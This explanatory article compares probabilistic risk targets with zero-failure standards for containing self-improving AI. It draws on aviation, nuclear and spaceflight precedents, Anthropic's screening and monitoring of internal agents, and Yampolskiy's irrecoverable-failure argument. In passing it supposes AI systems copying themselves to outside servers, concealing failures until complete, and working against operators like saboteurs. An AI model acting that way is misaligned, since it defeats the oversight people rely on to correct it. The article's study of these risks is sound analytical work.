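# Probabilistic risk targets and zero-failure standards for containing self-improving AI

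## Self-improving AI, containment and the two kinds of safety standard

Recursive self-improvement is when an AI system designs or modifies its successor, which then does the same. Containment is the set of measures operators use to keep an AI system's effects within limits they set and can enforce, including the means to stop it. Anyone containing a self-improving system has to decide how much failure to accept, and there are two alternative kinds of standard for this. A risk target sets a maximum probability or frequency for a defined harm, as in aircraft and nuclear engineering. A zero-failure standard requires that a defined failure never happen. Some researchers hold that risk targets cannot work for an AI system that rewrites itself, because one failure could be irreversible and because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail.

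*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of self-improving AI to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could build one better still. He also raised the containment problem, writing that such a machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in *What "RSI" means*, Scribner, 2026).

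### The basic terms

In a simple case of recursive self-improvement, a model writes the training code for the next model, which then writes the code for the one after. AI companies disagree about how much of this work AI must do alone for the term to apply. Some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, according to the Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job autonomously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the stricter definition, describing a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Under the looser definition, the process is years old, since people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. For a safety standard, whether each system shapes the next matters more than which definition is used, because a flaw in one system can then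 pass to later ones, even if a person is involved at each step.

Containment usually has several layers. An operator might run a model on computers with no internet connection, check each command before it takes effect, and keep a switch that cuts the power. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company screens every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions. The quality of the containment depends on what the screen missed, which this count doesn't include.

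The remaining terms come from older kinds of engineering, and a steam boiler will do for all of them.

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as the steam under pressure in a boiler. A *failure mode* is one particular way in which a system can fail. For example, the boiler's safety valve can rust shut, a weld can crack or a gauge can stick. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as in "one chance in 10,000 per year of a burst that kills the operator". A statement of risk needs both. A one-in-a-hundred chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of ten thousand deaths have the same expected loss, 0.01 deaths, but few people would treat them as the same risk.

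*Reliability* is the probability that something does its job when called on, or over a stated time. A valve that opens 999 times in 1,000 has a reliability of 0.999. Reliability differs from safety. A boiler that never lights is unreliable but harmless, and a perfectly reliable valve doesn't stop a cracked weld from failing. An AI system could also carry out a harmful instruction with complete reliability.

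*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after accounting for all safeguards. Suppose the pressure climbs too high once in ten years, and the valve then fails to open one time in 1,000. This would cause 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 bursts per year, or one in 10,000 years. The cracked weld adds to this risk, as does any failure mode that nobody thought of.

### The two standards side by side

Call the defined harm *H* and the period *T*. A risk target has the form

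P(*H* happens during *T*) ≤ *p*, with *p* greater than zero.

A zero-failure standard has no *p* in it. It requires that *H* not happen, during *T* or ever.

The two standards differ in more than strictness, because a risk target limits the chance of failure, while a zero-failure standard, in its plainest reading, prohibits any actual failure. Suppose a firm has 1,000 boilers, each exactly at a target of one burst in 10,000 years. It should expect a burst about every ten years, which would violate a zero-failure standard but not the risk target. Another firm might have far worse boilers that badly miss the target, yet go a decade without a burst and so far meet the zero-failure standard.

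Neither standard means anything until someone defines what counts as a failure. With Anthropic's screened agents, a rule that no agent may attempt a dangerous action would have been broken some 21,000 times in August. The count of blocked actions doesn't show whether a rule that no dangerous action may take effect would also have been broken.

A risk target also needs a unit, because the same "one in a billion" can allow very different numbers of failures. For a single system running without a break, one failure in a billion hours is one in about 114,000 years. For 30,000 agents working in parallel, with each agent's hours counted separately, the same rate allows a failure about every four years. If the target is one failure in a billion decisions instead, it allows one a month or more at a rate of more than a billion decisions a month.

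### Four meanings of "zero failure"

People who ask for zero failures may mean any of four things. Much of the disagreement over the standard arises because people respond to one of these demands with an argument about another.

*Zero observed* is a record of the past, such as a lift company's report that none of its lifts has fallen in twenty years. The record is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it, and monitoring at scale has to be selective. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a further check, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to human reviewers. If the reviewers found nothing wrong for a month, the record would be clean, but its value would depend on how well the automatic sorting had picked the 50.

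The rule of conduct, *zero tolerated*, requires a response to every failure. A railway follows it by investigating every time a train runs a red signal, even if that happens every week. Because the rule governs only how people respond to failures, the railway can also set a risk target without contradiction. The rule does assume that someone can still respond after a failure, and the argument from irrecoverable failure is an objection to that assumption.

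*Zero probability* is a claim that the system itself makes the harm impossible. An ordinary die, for example, cannot show a seven because its six faces are numbered one to six, and this is certain only as long as that description of the die stays true. Software engineers make the same kind of claim when they prove that a program can never reach a forbidden state. If the program rewrites itself, the claim lapses, because the proof describes the earlier version. A record without failures cannot establish zero probability, however long it is, because a harm with a probability of one in a trillion would also leave a clean record for a very long time.

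The last is a decision, *refusal to build*. A town that never builds a dam can be sure, without estimating anything, that no one will die in that dam's collapse. But it still has the floods that the dam would have held back, and its decision does not bind the next town upstream. Calls to halt or limit self-improvement belong here, since they are directed at the people who might build the system and set no requirements for its design.

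The usual objection to a zero-failure standard is that nothing has zero probability of failing. This is a strong reply to someone who wants a zero-probability guarantee, but someone who wants the system left unbuilt can agree with it and may even use it as a premise. Likewise, a company that cites its clean record shows only that it has observed no failures, which doesn't satisfy critics who asked for something else.

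### How far AI systems build their successors in late 2026

This is urgent because AI now does some of the work of making AI systems. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. It is the second-highest grade on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work reached at least the grade of collaboration between AI and people, and none reached full autonomy.

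According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. A bias common to both models would not show up as disagreement between them, so 26% is best read as a company's estimate of its own automation, and the steep rise since February is more informative than the exact figure.

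AI can do more of the work without speeding up progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out whether progress had sped up as a result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central result that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, though much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

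Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors. It also says that much of what the evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations.

If the doubling is real, the researchers behind it must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates by how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to double its pace. Efficiency gains come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments.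 If the two have equal weight, output scales with the square root of each, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times. Cotra then allows for easy ideas running out sooner and arrives at about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. These estimates of the required labour depend on the doubling, and at the low end of METR's range the pace rose by a factor of only 1.1, which would leave very little acceleration to explain.

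Google reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on the model of that name. On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. The newspaper uses the term loosely, to describe AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones, and such help can be large without yet making overall progress much faster. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements.

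The decisions still left to people are mostly about direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists choosing which problems matter, judging which results to trust, and recognising when an approach is a dead end. In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% and designed every experiment themselves. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

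Sceptics think that choosing the direction of research is what matters. Salvaggio cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on the research questions behind unpublished human papers, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and at abandoning approaches that had plainly failed. Anthropic, however, took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off on a detour and asked models for the next step. A judge (another Claude) preferred the model's choice to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments where the human choice could be improved on, so these percentages are weak evidence about who has the better judgement overall. The rise in five months is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that humans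 will have fewer decisions left to make.

The pace of progress already makes it hard to estimate the risk from these systems. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, though they thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date it covers. At twice the old pace, as much progress happens in sixteen weeks as used to happen in thirty-two.

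Can a probability bound the risk of an AI system that changes after people have assessed it? An inspector can certify that a boiler has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure because, apart from some wear, it will be the same boiler next year. When an AI system designs its own successor, the estimate applies only to the version that was assessed, which may be out of use by the time the assessment is published.

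## Risk targets: how an acceptable failure rate is chosen

A complete risk target has four parts: the harm, its maximum acceptable probability (such as one in 10,000), the unit of exposure (an hour, a year, one system or a whole fleet), and how confident an assessor must be that the true probability is below the maximum.

The unit matters as much as the probability. Suppose a boiler has probability *p* of bursting in any year, and each year is independent of the last. Its chance of bursting at least once in *n* years is

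1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which is close to *n* × *p* as long as that product is small. At one in 10,000 per year, a century of running gives 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or just under 1%. A town with a hundred such boilers accumulates 10,000 boiler-years over the century, and its chance of at least one burst is 63%. The boilers are the same in each case. The formula also needs *p* to stay constant, as it roughly does for a boiler.

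Whether a plant meets a target can also depend on how the rule handles uncertainty. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a plant's annual risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a design error makes it one in 1,000. The average of the two risks, weighted by those probabilities, is about one in 10,000. If the target is one in 100,000, the plant passes under a rule that requires 90% confidence but fails under a rule that uses the average. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the average for its safety goals, according to its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

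### Aircraft: one in a billion per flight hour

The best-known target limits each potentially catastrophic system failure in an aircraft to less than one per billion flight hours. It dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that hazards in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that severe accidents caused by these hazards should stay below one per 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred potentially catastrophic system failures and divided the total equally among them, which gave the one-in-a-billion limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells this history in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for large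 aircraft.

The limit was calculated from three round numbers. It applies to each type of failure, though it is easy to mistake for a limit on crashes. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours will fly 60 million hours in total. Over that time, a type of failure exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of happening. If all hundred types were at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be six. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals. It keeps them because decades of service have shown that aircraft are acceptably safe when engineers combine these figures with other rules.

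One of those rules is close to a zero-failure standard. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be, with narrow exceptions such as a failure that is wildly implausible physically. The FAA also won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The FAA doesn't apply its numerical target where it thinks nobody can estimate the probability of failure. Emergency evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the chance that a slide or an emergency light fails when people need it, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also thinks that assigning a probability to mistakes by pilots and mechanics is currently infeasible. These exemptions matter for AI because they show how a regulator with a mature numerical target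 handles hazards whose probability it can't estimate.

### Nuclear power: a thousandth of the risks people already run

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the lives of people who live nearby. To measure this, it proposed that a neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and it applied the same ratio to cancer. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the target for reactor accidents is at most one in 2 million. The commission judged this low enough that people living or working nearby would have no special concern about the plant, though it noted that a plant above the ratio would not necessarily be adding a significant risk.

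Deaths among neighbours come at the end of a long chain of events, so the NRC's staff mostly use two earlier events as stand-ins. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000. The staff used existing risk assessments to work out the second figure, which is the rate that would keep prompt deaths within the 0.1% objective.

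The first partly reflects what engineers could demonstrate. When the NRC's advisory committee proposed a limit of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for a large-scale fuel melt in 1980, it doubted that anyone could show a much lower rate with high confidence, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. It therefore added a separate limit on releases after a melt. A fleet of a hundred reactors exactly at the fuel-melt limit would average one damaged core per century.

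US nuclear plants get their licences by complying with NRC regulations, not by meeting these numerical goals. In 1990, the commissioners decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and told staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were adequate. That decision contradicts the claim in Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US operators have to demonstrate a core-damage rate below one in 10,000.

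The commissioners had also left sabotage out of the goals in 1983 because they saw no basis for measuring its risk. An AI system that works against its operators would be more like a saboteur than a mechanical fault, so the nuclear figures are a weak precedent for the failure that worries people most about self-improving AI.

### Spaceflight: 1 in 270 per mission

NASA tolerates far more risk to the astronauts it sends to the International Space Station. Its contracts with Boeing and SpaceX required the probability of losing the crew to be no more than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission, including launch and re-entry. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* reports a separate limit of 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry alone, which leaves about 1 in 590 for the months in between. NASASpaceflight's *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks*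 (2017) reports a looser "threshold" of 1 in 150 alongside the requirement.

The main comparison was the space shuttle, which was rated at 1 in 90 by the end of its programme, according to *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*. The new requirement was three times as strict. That article defines loss of crew as death or permanent disability, while *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements* defines it as death or serious injury, so even a famous target can be reported with inconsistent definitions of harm.

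In 2017, NASA's safety panel doubted that either company would reach 1 in 270. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, NASA later documented that both had, Boeing in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020.

Putting all these targets into one unit changes how they compare.

| Harm | Target as stated | Same target per year of continuous exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One type of catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | 1 in 114,000 |
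| All catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems (the British starting point) | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | 1 in 1,140 |
| Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release from a reactor | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss of a space station crew | 1 in 270 per 210-day mission | 1 in 155 |

Over a year of continuous operation, the aircraft limit for one type of failure (one in a billion per flight hour) is only about eleven times as strict as the core-damage limit (one in 10,000 per reactor-year), although the figures themselves differ by a factor of 100,000. This conversion is rough, since no aircraft flies all year and much of an astronaut's risk falls in the minutes of launch and re-entry. The harms also differ, because core damage does not necessarily kill anyone.

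### More deaths, lower tolerated frequency

Aviation regulators set lower limits on failure rates when the potential harm is worse. The FAA's limit falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity. It allows a slight loss of safety margin up to about once in 1,000 flight hours, a significant loss once in 100,000, serious or fatal injuries to a few people once in 10 million, and multiple deaths once in a billion.

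Other regulators draw a line on a graph with the number of deaths on one axis and the tolerated frequency on the other. If the frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, ten times the deaths means a tenth of the frequency, and expected deaths stay constant. Some regulators want the line to fall faster, because they regard one disaster that kills a thousand people as worse than a thousand accidents that kill one each. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the Dutch nuclear rule as an example. For an accident that kills 10 × *N* people, the maximum frequency per year is

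10⁻⁵ / *N*²

so the Netherlands tolerates ten deaths once in 100,000 years, a hundred deaths once in 10 million and a thousand deaths once in a billion. Expected deaths drop by a factor of ten at each step.

Acceptable accident rates vary widely between countries and industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits range from one in a million per year, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion per year, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. That is a factor of 100,000, so there is no standard figure for what society tolerates.

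Nobody designed these lines for extinction, but they can be extended to it. For eight billion deaths, the Dutch formula gives a limit of about one in 10²³ per year. A line that starts from the same point at ten deaths but falls only in inverse proportion to the number of deaths gives about one in 10¹⁴. No test could demonstrate either rate, so extending the ordinary logic of risk targets to extinction produces a target that works much like zero.

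### Proposals for AI

Most AI companies with safety policies set *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that trigger extra precautions. An example would be the ability to give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI compare these with *risk thresholds*, which limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For instance, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a terrorist group obtaining such a weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points.

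The case for risk thresholds is that they limit risk itself, which is what people care about. A capability may be harmless because nobody wants to misuse it or because defences are good, so a company that looks only at capabilities can be strict about one hazard and lax about another without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to estimate the risk first and then decide that the result is acceptable. Companies can still choose how to meet the limit.

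However, the risk from AI is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to count, researchers poorly understand why models fail, and some of the worst outcomes are ones nobody has thought of. A company that must keep its estimate below a limit also has a reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should for now use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the capability level at which risk crosses the limit. It would then base day-to-day decisions on capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates.

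This arrangement still requires the hard estimate, but at an earlier stage. If nobody can estimate how likely a given system is to escape control, nobody can identify the capability that brings that likelihood to the limit. But the company makes the estimate before a launch date depends on it, when outsiders have time to criticise it.

The baseline is also hard to choose. Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, a threshold should normally apply to the increase in risk. But each company could then argue that its model adds little risk beyond that of the models rivals are about to release anyway, and all of them could behave recklessly while meeting their targets. Koessler and colleagues raise this problem and ask for a clear definition of the baseline, without settling on one.

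In *Risk Tiers* (2025), the product of an expert meeting at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues propose sorting AI systems into bands by expected harm and fixing in advance what developers must do in each band. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They want risks quantified where possible, and consider cybersecurity a good candidate because small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones and give assessors incidents to count.

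They find the severity of loss of control hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. For hazards that are hard to quantify, assessors would describe a harmful scenario in full and treat partial versions of it as lower tiers. This works if the partial versions happen first and people notice them. The lower tiers would give no warning of a failure that happens all at once, or one that a capable system conceals until it is complete.

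### Are AI companies' thresholds weaker than nuclear ones?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and some AI safety organisations practise "safety revisionism". They say these groups have replaced established safety terms and methods with vaguer ones, and used talk of an arms race and existential risk to justify lower standards, especially for military uses. Societies decided during the Cold War how much risk to accept from nuclear systems, but no public has yet agreed on how much to accept from AI.

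Some evidence fits the criticism that AI developers use risk terms loosely. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used the term "risk thresholds" for limits defined by capability, without specifying likelihood or severity. Anthropic's 2026 assessment rated catastrophic risk from its models "low", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Regulators of other industries seem to use such qualitative thresholds very rarely.

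Defenders of the companies argue that the thresholds are different in kind more than weaker, because the companies limit what they can measure, and a made-up probability would only look more rigorous. They also argue that the nuclear standard is less strict than its reputation suggests. Its well-known numbers are benchmarks, and Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that a draft rule would loosen another part of the NRC's rules by dropping the requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable".

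The second reply leaves out the main difference, which is that a nuclear operator that meets no numerical target still faces binding regulations, inspections and a licence that the state can withdraw. Behrens and Özcan find the same pattern in aviation, food and medicines, where regulators commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that their products meet it. AI risk management, by contrast, relies mostly on the companies' own commitments. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore have good grounds for saying that AI companies decide for themselves what the public must tolerate. We can't tell whether the companies' thresholds are numerically weaker while they publish no numbers.

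### Compton's three in a million, and what experts expect

Campaigners who want a numerical limit on extinction risk usually cite the Manhattan Project. Some of its scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As the story goes, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to stop if the probability was higher than three in a million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, repeats this story in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*.

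The historical evidence for the figure is weak. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. His memoir, published three years earlier, describes the fear but doesn't give the number. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem during the war, later insisted that the reaction was impossible and that there had never been any such probability. If Bethe was right, the physicists relied on a claim, grounded in known physics, that the probability was zero, so the episode is a poor precedent for a risk target.

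Max Tegmark of MIT and three co-authors borrowed Compton's name for the "Compton constant" in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). It is the probability that a race to build superhuman AI ends in humans losing control, and they put it above 90%. The constant only estimates the risk, so judging whether that risk is acceptable requires a separate threshold. Tegmark has urged companies to calculate the constant before they build such systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that developers should have to show an extinction risk far below the figures some heads of AI companies have given.

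Joe Rogero, who wrote the MIRI essay and once assessed risks at ExxonMobil, tried placing AI on a *risk matrix*, the chart industrial engineers use to sort hazards by probability and consequence. The highest risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. For AI, he took human extinction as the worst credible outcome. For its probability, he used the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. An ordinary risk matrix includes probabilities that high, but extinction is far worse than any consequence on it. The lower figure, 5%, is about 17,000 times three in a million.

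Rogero gives some reasons not to take the comparison at face value. The survey figure is a total for the whole field, while the refinery figure is annual and covers a single hazard. Spread evenly over a century, 5% is about one in 1,950 per year. Divided equally among ten developers, that is about one in 19,500 per developer per year, which is lower than the refinery's figure. But the conversion doesn't change the harm, which is everyone's death rather than the single death in the refinery's figure.

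A better objection is that survey answers are opinions. An assessor can trace a nuclear risk estimate back to pumps and valves, but can't do anything similar for superintelligence. Experts also disagree enormously, and Rogero's own estimate is far above the median. These problems weaken any claim that the risk *is* 5%, but they don't help a developer much. In other industries the company has to show that it meets the target, and a wide spread of expert opinion is evidence that no one has shown the risk to be low.

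### Can benefits buy a risk of extinction?

Koessler and colleagues hold that anyone setting a risk threshold should always consider the benefits, and that larger benefits can justify a higher threshold. Shipping regulators have done this by taking aviation as a model of acceptable safety, calculating its economic benefit per life lost, and applying that ratio to ships. A similar calculation for AI could compare expected deaths with lives saved. A 1% risk of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, so a project would pass if it were expected to save more than 80 million lives. Supporters can add that during any delay people will die of diseases that better AI might have cured.

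Critics object that accepting losses in exchange for gains works in shipping because voyages repeat. Thousands of voyages produce both losses and gains, and regulators can adjust the rules after each wreck. Extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to benefit. Critics also object that most of the people who would bear the risk from AI have had no say, whereas NASA's astronauts know their odds and choose to fly. Finally, a count of expected deaths among people now alive leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

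The nuclear goals suggest another limit on trading risk for benefit. The NRC asked that the risks of nuclear power be comparable to or less than those of "viable competing technologies", meaning other ways of generating electricity. By that reasoning, the developer of a self-improving system could claim only the benefits it would add beyond those of slower development or of narrower tools that cure the same diseases.

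Someone who holds that no benefit can justify any risk of extinction has in effect set the threshold at zero, and must then forbid every activity that could conceivably lead to extinction. Even Compton, by Buck's account, would have accepted a small risk to build the bomb before Germany did.

British nuclear regulation offers a middle course. A risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, whatever the benefits. Between that and one in a million, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For AI, regulators would set a ceiling on extinction risk and then not raise it, whatever benefits a developer promised. Benefits could still influence where they set it, but Caputo and colleagues think AI's benefits cannot yet be measured well enough to compare them with the risks. A developer who argues that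 the benefits justify a higher ceiling therefore needs to estimate both the extinction risk and the extra good that its system would do, and nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate either.

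## The case for allowing no failures

Some people reject the search for an acceptable failure rate when the system is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans at almost everything. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for a decade that the safeguards on such a system must never fail. The argument, as he and others have built it up since 2010, has four steps:

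1. A single failure of a superintelligent system may be irrecoverable, so that afterwards people can no longer correct the system or repair the harm.
2. Engineers therefore cannot learn from such a failure and do better next time.
3. The system will have chances to fail again and again, with no end date.
4. So any fixed failure rate above zero eventually means catastrophe.

### One failure may be final

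Yampolskiy starts from computer security. When a thief steals a credit card number, the bank issues a new card, so security engineers can settle for making successful attacks rarer. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, hold that the designers of a superintelligent system would have to stop every attack, because "you only have one chance to succeed". (The co-author, one M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.)

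They support this with a list of AI failures from 1959 to 2016, which includes trading software that set off a stock market crash, a patrol robot that ran into a child and a Twitter chatbot that turned abusive. They conclude from it that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. They also expect the damage to grow with the range of tasks a system can do. A spam filter that fails loses an email, while a system that can act in every domain can fail in all of them. The list is good evidence that AI systems keep failing, but not of how bad a superintelligent system's failure would be, because it includes no such system.

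Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also treat failure as binary, so that people either control a superintelligence or they don't. That is too strong as a general claim, because if an AI system copied itself to an outside server, for example, engineers might find the copy and delete it. Yampolskiy (2020) allows for this in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, where he writes that people may get several attempts at controlling weaker systems but only one at the worst case, which he takes to be a recursively self-improving superintelligence.

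Failures therefore become irrecoverable above some threshold of capability, and nobody knows where that threshold is. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say that telling narrow AI projects apart from those that might produce a general intelligence is an open problem. Self-improvement makes this harder because a system could improve itself past the threshold between assessments.

### No end to the exposure

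In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers would have to write the most complex software ever made, get it right on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. In September 2026, on the podcast The Great Simplification, he added that the system must not make a single mistake, no matter how much it improves itself, who tries to misuse it, or whether someone hacks it.

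The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had already applied this reasoning to self-improvement. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) point out that an AI whose plan fails can update its picture of the world and try another. Rewriting its own code is more dangerous, because a bad change can damage the part of the system that would have noticed the mistake. They thought an AI might have to make a million such changes in a row without a catastrophic error. Even a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per change would then make at least one catastrophe more likely than not.

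They thought designers might be able to meet this demand. A computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic, so it might be possible to get strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, including how it will rewrite itself. Nobody could guarantee the results of its actions. They drew on an approach from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter. Yampolskiy thinks no such guarantee is possible, partly because of mathematical limits on what anyone can verify.

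Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, and several colleagues argue more generally that someone who keeps taking a small chance of losing everything, which they call ruin, will eventually lose everything.

This conclusion depends on the risk from each version staying above some fixed level. If the first version of a system carries a 1% risk and each successor carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 2%, however many successors there are. Advocates of zero failures therefore need a reason why the risk won't keep falling. Yampolskiy argues that defenders have to protect against every possible attack while an attacker needs only one, and that the gap in ability between people and AI will keep widening. He concedes that people can keep up for a while. He has no measurements of how fast the risk would fall or rise from one version to the next, which is an empirical question.

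### How aircraft became safe

The claim that engineers need failures to learn from has much better evidence, mostly from aviation. John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, set out to explain how regulators can know that a critical system in a new airliner will fail less than once in a billion hours. No test programme could run long enough to measure that rate directly. Officially, regulators test the parts and multiply their failure probabilities. If two independent units each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

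Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that this method shouldn't work at such extreme levels of reliability. Every test differs from real flight in some respects, and nobody can be sure they have found all the differences that matter. For example, the FAA checks that an engine can survive bird strikes by firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, and experts still dispute which birds to use, how many and at what speed. An error too small to matter in most engineering can invalidate a claim that a system fails only once in a billion hours.

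Yet airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer argues that this is because regulators in practice rely on the record of earlier aircraft. A new airliner is an old one with modest changes, so regulators check that the changes do no harm and assume the rest will perform as before. Manufacturers keep designs stable even when changes promise large fuel savings. They held off on electronic flight controls and composite materials until military aircraft had used them for decades.

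The designs became safe because the industry investigated its accidents. After the loss of two de Havilland Comets in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had cracked the fuselage at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had missed. Airliners now have oval windows. Flying was once much more dangerous. There were 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, and Downer's review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* estimates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 a year.

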